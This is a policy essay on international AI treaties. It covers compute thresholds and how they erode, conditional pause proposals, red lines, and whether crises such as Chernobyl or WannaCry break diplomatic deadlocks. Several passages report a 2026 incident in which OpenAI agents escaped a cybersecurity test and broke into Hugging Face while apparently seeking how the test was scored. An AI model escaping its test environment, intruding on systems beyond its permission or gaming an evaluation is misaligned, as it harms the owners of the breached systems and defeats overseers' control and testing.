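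Another objection is that tracking researchers and centralising chips would help authoritarian governments. The authors answer that the current course is worse, because a company that built superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it. They suggest safeguards such as narrow legal powers and multilateral controls. However, Article IX lets a researcher's own government oversee the interviews, which would discourage honest answers in a country that punishes disclosure.

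The enforcement article is probably the hardest for governments to accept. It rests on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and governments have long disagreed about whether a state may strike before one. The stated rationale is that an explicit threat deters better than a vague one and that writing it down allows limits on the use of force. A state that attacked would have to publish its reasons and could not annex territory. These rules might restrain a strike on a small country, but a strike on an American or Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war whatever the treaty allowed.

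The paper acknowledges that its proposed agreement would give up the American lead and that the political will for it does not exist, so it outlines stages. The two powers would first pledge not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most dangerous systems every year, and announce large training runs in advance. They would negotiate limits only after that. The incident channel planned in September 2026 belongs to the second stage, although the two governments have not published the pledge on cyberattacks that would come first.

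### A conditional pause and a list of red lines

Other outside drafts would begin regulation at very different amounts of compute. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Sixteen H100s would pass the lowest threshold in under two days, so it would cover many university laboratories. The highest is the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Some drafts also reserve the largest training runs for a joint international laboratory.

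The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed in 2025, would have government AI safety institutes set and revise its compute threshold rather than fix a number in the text. Any developer training a model above the threshold, civilian or military, would have to let an institute test the model at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms would audit the developer's security and management. If an institute was not convinced that the risk was acceptable, the developer's government would have to pause the project. Cloud providers would have to identify their customers and report how much compute each one uses.

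A paused project could resume once its developer had satisfied the institute, so the halt need not be permanent. The main objection is that the tests are too immature to be relied on in this way. The authors accept this criticism and would have institutes also demand other evidence, including a safety case, in which the developer sets out the dangers and argues that it has kept each below an agreed level. That moves the burden of proof to the developer, but an institute still has to judge the argument.

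The institute would also often judge companies from its own country and face pressure to pass a national champion. Foreign governments would have to accept the result, since security rules might keep their own testers out. The paper recommends that institutes recognise each other's findings and suggests that an international body carry out inspections. When the paper was written, China had no official institute, although five Chinese organisations did similar work between them.

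The Global Call for AI Red Lines is an appeal to governments rather than a draft treaty. The journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, with more than 200 prominent signatories. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, and to enforce the agreement. Its organisers suggest prohibitions, such as bans on AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance and systems that copy themselves without permission, but leave governments to choose the prohibitions.

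| | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues | Global Call for AI Red Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Approval above 10^22 FLOP, ban above 10^24 | Audits above a threshold that institutes set; pause if the risk is unacceptable | A forbidden use or behaviour |
| Scope | Training, chips and research | Large models, their developers and cloud providers | Whatever governments put on the list |
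| Parties | United States and China first, then as many states as possible | Must include the United States and China | All governments |
| Existing models | May run on monitored chips; further training capped | No separate rule | Covered if they cross a line |
| End of restrictions | When the council agrees | When the developer satisfies the institute | None intended |

Red lines can apply to models that already exist. OpenAI had already trained the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so a limit on new training would not have stopped them, whereas a ban on unauthorised break-ins would at least have applied. But governments agree most easily on lines they don't expect to cross. In 2024 the United States and China affirmed human control over nuclear launches, without any means of checking it, while states have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years without agreeing on a ban. Supporters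 of the appeal answer that governments have prohibited dangerous technologies before, including biological weapons. Those prohibitions took years to negotiate, and negotiations on frontier AI have not begun, though the appeal's deadline is weeks away.

### Why a stored draft ages

A fixed compute threshold gets looser every year as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it falls 27-fold in three years, or 216-fold if the yearly drop is sixfold.

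Scher and colleagues use the threefold rate, which comes from a 2024 paper on language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. That paper estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The interval corresponds to efficiency gains of roughly 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, so the sixfold rate is slightly above its upper end. Compounded over three years, the gains range from about 6-fold to nearly 150-fold.

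The real uncertainty is larger, because Ho and colleagues measured how well models up to 2023 predicted text, which may be a poor guide to how quickly the compute needed for hacking or biological skills falls. Progress also comes in jumps. They estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, by itself cut the compute needed for text prediction about 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

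The table applies three rates to a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today, the most the MIRI agreement would allow.

| Annual improvement | Compute needed after 3 years | Time on 16 H100s after 3 years, at 40 percent | Falls below 10^22 FLOP after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 10 months | 8 years |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 67 days | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP | 8 days | 2.6 years |

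The last column shows when anyone could train such a model without permission. The limit on unmonitored chips becomes less effective at the same rate. To give the same assurance after three years at the threefold annual rate, the limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to about 0.6. At the sixfold rate it would fall to 0.07, less than a powerful gaming card, and inspectors would have to monitor people's homes. The paper describes such monitoring as unacceptable and perhaps impossible, and gives this as its main reason for restricting research.

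The ban on research would slow this process only after the agreement took effect, and until then research continues. At the threefold rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP in December 2026 would achieve what took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP when the authors published their draft. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was trained with about that much compute, and the authors had deliberately set the limit below it.

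The draft's treatment of existing models is also dated. It lets people keep using them because, in August 2025, the models in use did not obviously seem able to do much to advance superintelligence. If the agreement took effect tomorrow, models released since then would also count as existing. The authors warn that each year of delay makes it harder to check what models are being used for, and might eventually make it impossible.

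### Annexes, capability tests and reviews

One remedy is to put the numbers in a technical annex that a standing body can change. Under the MIRI agreement, the director-general could change the training thresholds immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This would allow a quick response to a sudden discovery, while either power could still veto a permanent change.

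Such a power would still alarm governments, because an official whom voters can't remove could halt a company's projects for a month. MIRI's earlier draft would have alarmed them more, because it let a majority of the council members present make the change permanent if the council couldn't reach consensus within 24 hours. With the minimum of ten members present, six votes would have been enough, and neither the United States nor China could have vetoed the change.

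The Montreal Protocol is a precedent, since its parties can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten controls on chemicals it already covers. But in 2006 a US appeals court ruled that some later decisions by the parties were not law that American courts could enforce. The court was partly concerned that letting an international body make American law would raise constitutional problems. Senators would probably raise the same concern about a body that could lower a training threshold.

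Negotiators could reduce the problem by writing the expected changes into the treaty. For example, the threshold could fall threefold every year unless the council decided otherwise. Parliaments would then know what they were ratifying. If the true rate were sixfold, the threshold would be eight times too high after three years. If it were 1.8-fold, the threshold would be almost five times too low and would block training that the parties had meant to allow. The standing body would have to correct a smaller error than with a fixed threshold, so it could have narrower powers.

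A rule based on capability would not become outdated in this way. A ban on models that help a novice make a biological weapon would still cover those models even if they needed much less compute. Scher and colleagues would prefer such a rule, but nobody can reliably predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do. By the time testing reveals the dangerous ability, someone could already have stolen the model.

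Tests must also produce results that governments will accept. Scholefield and colleagues discuss a proposal by the researcher Luca Righetti to work backwards from evidence that would persuade policymakers. His hypothetical example is a randomised trial of whether AI helps non-experts create biological weapons. Such a trial would be far more convincing than a biology exam, but it would take time, and its organisers would have to stop participants from completing a weapon. Capability tests therefore work best as a second check on models selected by compute.

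Scheduled reviews need no new powers, but they have to be frequent. The MIRI agreement's conferences are three years apart, and in that time the compute needed for a given capability would fall 27-fold at the threefold annual rate. Other proposals reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues include meeting in Geneva at least once a year and making revisions every couple of months. Over two months, the compute needed would fall by only about a sixth, or a quarter at the sixfold rate. Diplomats can't hold a conference that often, so frequent review again means handing the work to a technical body.

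### Whether the rules have to come first

Some supporters of a treaty think outside drafters worry too much about details. They argue that governments with a clear shared goal can work out the rules during negotiations, when each learns what the others will concede. The Baruch Plan of 1946 had detailed rules but failed because the two sides could not agree on how to reach their common aim. Governments later controlled nuclear weapons through a series of narrower treaties. The Pandemic Agreement, by contrast, began without a shared idea of what it should achieve, and much of the result is general. For AI, they say, governments need only agree to ban building superintelligence until it is safe, and to update the rules when someone finds a way around them.

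Some of the history supports this argument. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspections to later agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The argument is also a good reason not to delay talks until researchers find the correct threshold, since any threshold would soon need changing. It is too early to rule out American or Chinese consent, because neither government has said what it would want in return.

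But the two governments don't clearly share the goal. Xi asks for human control of AI, while Trump has called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. Neither a detailed text nor one that leaves the details until later can close that gap. The nuclear example also took 22 years, from the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty could leave inspections for later partly because the agency that would carry them out had existed since 1957. AI has no such agency, so someone would have to design one.

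The argument for preparing a treaty text in advance is that it saves time later. Scher and colleagues want measures to be ready when leaders decide to act. The chemical weapons negotiators finished quickly once the United States had made its main concessions, because they already had draft articles. The postponed annex to the Pandemic Agreement shows the drawback of leaving a central bargain until later. But the United States rejected the biological weapons protocol in 2001 even though its text was nearly complete.

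Too much detail can also make a draft harder to accept. A government that might accept inspections could reject the whole MIRI agreement because its threshold would forbid training runs that companies already carry out routinely, or because of its article on military strikes. Outside drafters could leave the numbers blank, give a method for calculating them, and offer several versions of the articles on enforcement and exit. Negotiators could then start talks before settling those questions, and would still have written procedures for registering chips, requesting inspections and protecting whistleblowers.

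## Whether a crisis or a change of government breaks a deadlock

A treaty text kept in reserve is useful only if the governments that rejected it change their minds. A crisis or a new government can have that effect. In 1986 states adopted a convention on reporting nuclear accidents five months after the explosion at the Chernobyl power plant. COVID-19 killed far more people, but almost seven years after it appeared, states still can't sign the treaty it prompted.

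### The case for preparing for a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) predicts that the deadlock over AI will last until something goes badly wrong. The paper, which the British think tank Chatham House published in March 2026, attributes the deadlock mainly to incentives. The United States can regulate its own companies whenever it likes, so it gains little from a treaty that constrains them. China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights and training methods. Smaller countries worry more about getting AI than about limiting it. Governments also lack the money and staff to check what companies tell them. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which the paper says is less than the major laboratories spend in a week.

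A crisis could break a deadlock by making a treaty harder to refuse. In normal times, many ministries, companies and legislators can stop a treaty. In an emergency, decisions pass to a few people with special powers, as they did to central banks and finance ministries in 2008, and anyone who objects risks being blamed for the next failure. The effect is temporary, because the old objections return once public attention moves on.

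The paper's scenarios cover three kinds of risk. People could misuse AI, for example to make a pathogen or stage a coup. A system could malfunction, as when an autonomous weapon picks the wrong target and starts a conflict. Or a country could come to depend on a few AI providers whose simultaneous failure would stop its banks, hospitals and food deliveries. One failure could also cause another. For example, a cyberattack could set off a market panic.

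Wilkinson and colleagues compare the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19. They conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when the harm is undeniable and falls about equally on all the major powers, and when the field already has trusted experts and working institutions.

They therefore want governments to prepare treaties in modules, so that negotiators can use the part that fits the crisis. States would agree on the scope, main duties and wording in advance. They would also agree on red lines, each linked to a planned response, such as emergency reporting if someone used AI to design a biological weapon. National AI safety institutes would get formal emergency powers, and developers would build in ways to shut their systems down.

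The paper suggests that states could draft such texts more easily in calm times, because they could leave enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty for later. This is a weakness in the plan because the United States and China are far apart on verification, and a module that postponed it would lack the part that takes longest to write.

The paper's precedent is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, strong greenhouse gases used in cooling. An American-led draft was ready years before governments agreed to it. But the drafters were adding to the Montreal Protocol, which already had members, funding and reporting rules, and no sudden disaster prompted the amendment. The case is good evidence for drafting early, but not for expecting a crisis to get a draft adopted.

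### Leicht and the Washington Naval Treaty

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Anton Leicht argues that preventive agreements on AI are nearly impossible, however well drafted. He makes the same point about incentives and adds that governments keep changing their minds about what AI is. A ministry might negotiate a compromise on consumer protection this year, and its president might discard it next year after deciding that AI is a matter of national security. Leicht recalls that the EU's AI Act began as technical market regulation and almost failed once AI became a major political subject.

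Leicht expects international rules to come from many small emergencies, each of which produces a narrow deal. His main historical example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The victors of the First World War kept building warships for more than three years after it ended, despite the cost. In his account, they stopped because Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships, not because good arguments persuaded them.

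The treaty supports his argument fairly well. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years and capped each fleet's total tonnage, in a ratio of 5:5:3 for the first three. The conference took less than three months. Taxpayers were tired of paying, and the US Congress had pressed the new president, Warren Harding, to seek a deal, but no single disaster caused it. Rivals could also count battleships without inspectors, which helped. However, the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so the navies competed in those instead. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave.

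Governments had a financial reason to limit battleships in 1922 that they lack for frontier AI. They paid for the battleships themselves, so stopping construction saved them money. Private investors pay for most AI training, and Trump values the industry partly for the wealth it creates. Public anger about data centres could create some similar pressure, but for now the US government would see a limit as a loss of income.

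Leicht wants policy researchers to prepare short proposals in advance, written in the language of the officials who would use them. Leaders at a late-night crisis meeting should be able to adopt one part of a proposal without the rest. He would rather have rough plans for many possible triggers than one polished design. He also wants someone to brief governments that often mediate, such as Switzerland, Qatar and India, so that they understand AI before they host talks.

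This is close to the Chatham House plan in practice. The main difference is that Wilkinson and colleagues want states to settle the core of the text beforehand, while Leicht doubts that they will and relies more on outside experts. The Chernobyl negotiations give some evidence of how much that difference matters.

### What negotiators had ready before Chernobyl

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union took nearly three days to disclose it. On 21 May the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decided to have experts draft two agreements, one on reporting accidents and one on emergency help. Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna on 21 July and finished both drafts by 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's members adopted them at a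 special session that ended on 26 September. The first agreement, the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), needed the consent of only three states to enter into force, and it did so on 27 October.

The experts could work this fast because the agency already had most of the content. In May 1984 a group from 19 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, had written the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) as advice for neighbouring countries that wanted to make their own arrangements.

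| | Guidelines written in 1984 | Convention of 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| What to report | A release that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" | The same test in nearly the same words |
| When | "Forthwith" | "Forthwith" |
| Facts to send | The facility, the accident's time and nature, the release, the weather, protective measures, monitoring results | The same, plus the cause and how the release will probably behave |
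| Contact points | Available 24 hours a day | Available continuously |
| Confidentiality | Covers all the information | Covers only what the sender gives in confidence |
| Legal force | None | A duty towards affected states and the IAEA |

The convention therefore took its threshold and most of its reporting list from the guidelines. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reported that the guidelines had "served as the basis" for the convention. The negotiators added the legal duty, a role for the IAEA in passing on warnings, a procedure for disputes and the option of provisional application. The agency had also published guidelines on emergency help in January 1984, and the preamble of the second convention refers to them.

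This supports the Chatham House version of preparation more than Leicht's. Soviet experts had helped write the guidelines, so in 1986 Moscow was agreeing to make binding what its own people had already recommended. Even a good draft from a think tank would not have had that advantage. The guidelines also contradict Leicht's claim that useful preventive work between governments is nearly impossible, although they were a modest, non-binding text that the two superpowers could agree on without giving up much.

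The speed of the negotiations limited what the convention could do. The conference did not adopt a Dutch proposal that states voluntarily report every accident that required emergency measures outside the plant. It also declined to cover accidents with nuclear weapons, though the five nuclear powers promised to report those likely to affect a neighbour. Each government still judges for itself whether contamination is likely to cross a border. The head of the Soviet delegation blamed the delay in April on a failure to realise that contamination would cross the border, so the convention might have permitted the same delay. Hans Blix, who led the IAEA, called the text "the common denominator that was achievable today".

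The early-warning system agreed after Chernobyl did not require any government to close a reactor. Most delegations wanted to keep nuclear power and restore public confidence in it, and the system helped with both. An agreement on reactor safety took until 1994, and it relies mostly on countries reviewing each other's reports. Chernobyl is therefore a good precedent for a treaty on reporting AI incidents, but a poor one for limits on AI training.

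### Crises that produced little

WannaCry may be a closer parallel to the AI incidents of 2026. In May 2017 this program locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and displayed a demand for payment to release them. The disruption to British hospitals cost £92 million. An independent researcher stopped its spread the same evening by buying a web domain. Two months earlier, Microsoft had offered a fix for the flaw that WannaCry exploited.

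After the WannaCry attack of 2017, Britain changed how it handles cyber emergencies, but there was little international response. Wilkinson and colleagues say this was because no institution had jurisdiction or a mechanism ready. They also say the attack helped clarify what states may not do in cyberspace, but governments had developed the relevant UN norms by 2015, so WannaCry can only have reinforced them.

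COVID-19 had the scale that WannaCry lacked. The official death toll is above 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths run from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. An international institution, WHO, was also in place, but it could not compel governments to cooperate. They disputed where the virus came from, blamed each other and competed for vaccines. The pandemic led to the Pandemic Agreement, which still lacks its annex.

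A large disaster and an existing institution were therefore not enough. The two cases also differ in what governments had to promise, which was mostly information after Chernobyl but vaccines and access to virus samples after COVID-19. Promising vaccines cost drug companies money, and promising samples reduced poorer countries' bargaining power. Limits on frontier AI would require at least as great a sacrifice from the countries that build it.

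Even in the financial crisis, the paper's best example of a successful response, the main result was not a treaty. Governments created the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's banks, without a treaty. The Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold are binding only in countries that write them into national law. This worked fairly well because each major economy already had a bank regulator with legal powers, whereas AI has no equivalent set of regulators.

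### The incidents of 2026

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the July attack on Hugging Face. It judged that these agents were mainly trying to learn how the cybersecurity test they had escaped was scored.

Most of the political response came in September. On 12 September Dario Amodei's essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Employees of the companies also pressed them to act in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On 23 September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI briefed the UN Security Council, where Amodei argued for narrow agreements.

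Two days later Washington and Beijing announced their channel for AI incidents. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. No government used the incidents to open treaty talks on frontier AI.

The breach may have been too small, though size can't be the whole explanation, since COVID-19 was enormous and produced little. The breach damaged a company's systems, whereas Chernobyl had killed 31 people by September 1986 and spread fallout across Europe. Voters could also understand contaminated food more easily than a swarm of AI agents looking for a scoring program.

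It may also be too soon to expect a treaty. By early December, less than five months had passed since the breach. The nuclear convention took about that long from accident to adoption, but the IAEA board had ordered a draft within 25 days. No AI body has a mandate to order one, including the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue, and this explains the absence of a draft better than the lack of time does. Limits on training would take much longer to negotiate, so the incidents could still contribute to them.

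The kind of shock probably mattered most. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, so Washington could treat the breach as a domestic problem and leave OpenAI to repair its own testing. Chernobyl's fallout crossed borders, and Germany and Sweden could not protect their people properly without information from Moscow. No foreign government depended on the United States for information in that way after the breach.

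The people who called for restraint were also poorly placed to start a treaty. Company heads can make promises at once, but they can't commit states. Beijing had also dismissed Amodei's essay as an attempt at containment. The accord then let Trump respond visibly while giving up little, and the channel let both presidents do the same.

A larger accident of the same kind might therefore lead to American legislation rather than a treaty. If American AI agents damaged a Chinese power grid, China might suspect an attack and respond with blame, as governments did over COVID-19. A treaty would be more likely if one system harmed several powers at once and their experts could agree on the cause.

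The incident channel is the closest counterpart so far to the early-warning convention. If American and Chinese officials wrote down, even if only as advice, what counts as an incident and which facts to send, they would have something like the 1984 guidelines in place before the next accident.

### New governments and old objections

A change of government can remove a country's objection to a treaty without a crisis. In 2006 the United States cast the only vote against a UN resolution to begin work on a treaty regulating the arms trade. UN experts did preparatory work anyway. In October 2009 President Barack Obama's administration agreed to negotiate if the conference worked by consensus. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text in March 2013, so its supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days. The United States signed that September, but the Senate never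 approved the treaty, and in 2019 President Donald Trump announced that the country would not join.

A new US president made the arms trade negotiations possible, and a later one ended American participation. A change of president worked against the biological weapons protocol, which the United States rejected six months after George W. Bush took office. Supporters of a treaty who wait for a friendlier government risk losing the current one, which might have accepted it.

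Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, according to *Balance of power latest* (Miller, 2026). Republicans had held the Senate by 53 seats to 47, according to *US Midterm Election Results 2026* (Outlook India, 2026). The day after the election, *US midterm election results 2026* (The Indian Express, 2026) listed 54 Senate seats for Democrats and their independent allies, with two races undecided. The new Congress meets in January.

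With 54 to 56 seats, Democrats would still need 11 to 13 Republican votes to approve a treaty. The Senate also can't vote on a treaty that no president has submitted, and Trump's term runs until January 2029. The new majority can still hold hearings, challenge nominees and pass bills. A law that required companies to report AI incidents would make any later agreement easier to carry out, but Trump could veto it, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

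The UN is also due to change leaders. António Guterres, who has pushed for AI rules throughout his second term, leaves on 31 December 2026. The UN typically appoints a successor between October and December of the final year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Will Be the Next UN Secretary-General?* (2026). The Security Council had held ten informal votes by 30 November without agreeing on one, according to UA.News' *The UN Security Council Has Not Agreed on a Successor to Guterres* (2026), which relays a report by the Guardian.

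A candidate for UN secretary-general needs nine of the Security Council's 15 votes and no veto. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led with 11 votes, but two permanent members opposed her. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight votes, with one permanent member against her. At least one permanent member also opposed Rafael Grossi of Argentina, who became head of the IAEA in 2019. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said the UN might need an interim leader. Massoud (2026) points out in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?* that the UN Charter has no rule for this situation.

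A Secretary-General can propose ideas, bring governments together and draw the Security Council's attention to a danger, but can't give a negotiating mandate. Guterres wanted a binding deal on autonomous weapons by 2026 and did not get it. The selection process also discourages bold promises, since the United States could veto a candidate who campaigned for binding AI rules. An interim Secretary-General would probably have even less authority to start something new.

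Five new members join the Security Council in January, including Austria, one of the seven states that proposed a protocol on autonomous weapons. Panama, another of the seven, leaves the Council. Neither change affects the permanent members' vetoes.

A new government in one country would not be enough to secure limits on frontier AI. If the next American president wanted a treaty, China would still have to want one at the same time, and by then it might have caught up or fallen further behind. The chemical weapons talks succeeded after both Moscow and Washington had changed their positions, over about four years. A draft could help by staying available after one government changes its mind until the other does.

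### The risks of waiting for a crisis

A crisis may come too late for governments to contain the harm. Soviet workers enclosed the damaged Chernobyl reactor in concrete within months, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once other people have copied it. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and caused harm, the developer might be unable to stop it while governments negotiated. Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach second-best for reasons like these. Leicht would reply that a preventive treaty isn't available, so comparing it with a reactive one is pointless. That is a fair answer about comprehensive treaties, but the 1984 guidelines suggest that smaller preventive steps can be available.

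A frightening demonstration of what AI can do may also make governments want more of it. If an AI agent disabled a country's power grid, some defence ministries would see it as a weapon they lacked. The atomic bombs of 1945 led to the first plans for international control, and also to the Soviet Union's urgent effort to build its own bomb.

Haste also produces bad rules. Leicht cites the Treaty of Versailles as a warning, because anger at Germany after the First World War influenced it more than expert advice did. His preferred model, the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, was narrow and had broad support, but it did not last either. Wilkinson and colleagues add that rich countries wrote most of the financial rules that followed the 2008 crisis, while poorer countries had little say even though the crisis had hurt them too. Something similar could easily happen with AI if a few governments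 met at short notice.

The Security Council adopted its counter-terrorism resolution 1373 17 days after the attacks of September 2001. The resolution did not define terrorism, which left governments free to use the laws it required against political opponents. If an emergency resolution on AI left "loss of control" or "misuse" undefined, a government could similarly use it to demand access to companies' systems or to monitor its critics.

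Negotiators could reduce the danger by using definitions that governments have already agreed on and by giving emergency rules an expiry date. States would then have to defend the rules again in calmer conditions, but a power that accepted limits only under pressure could let them lapse.
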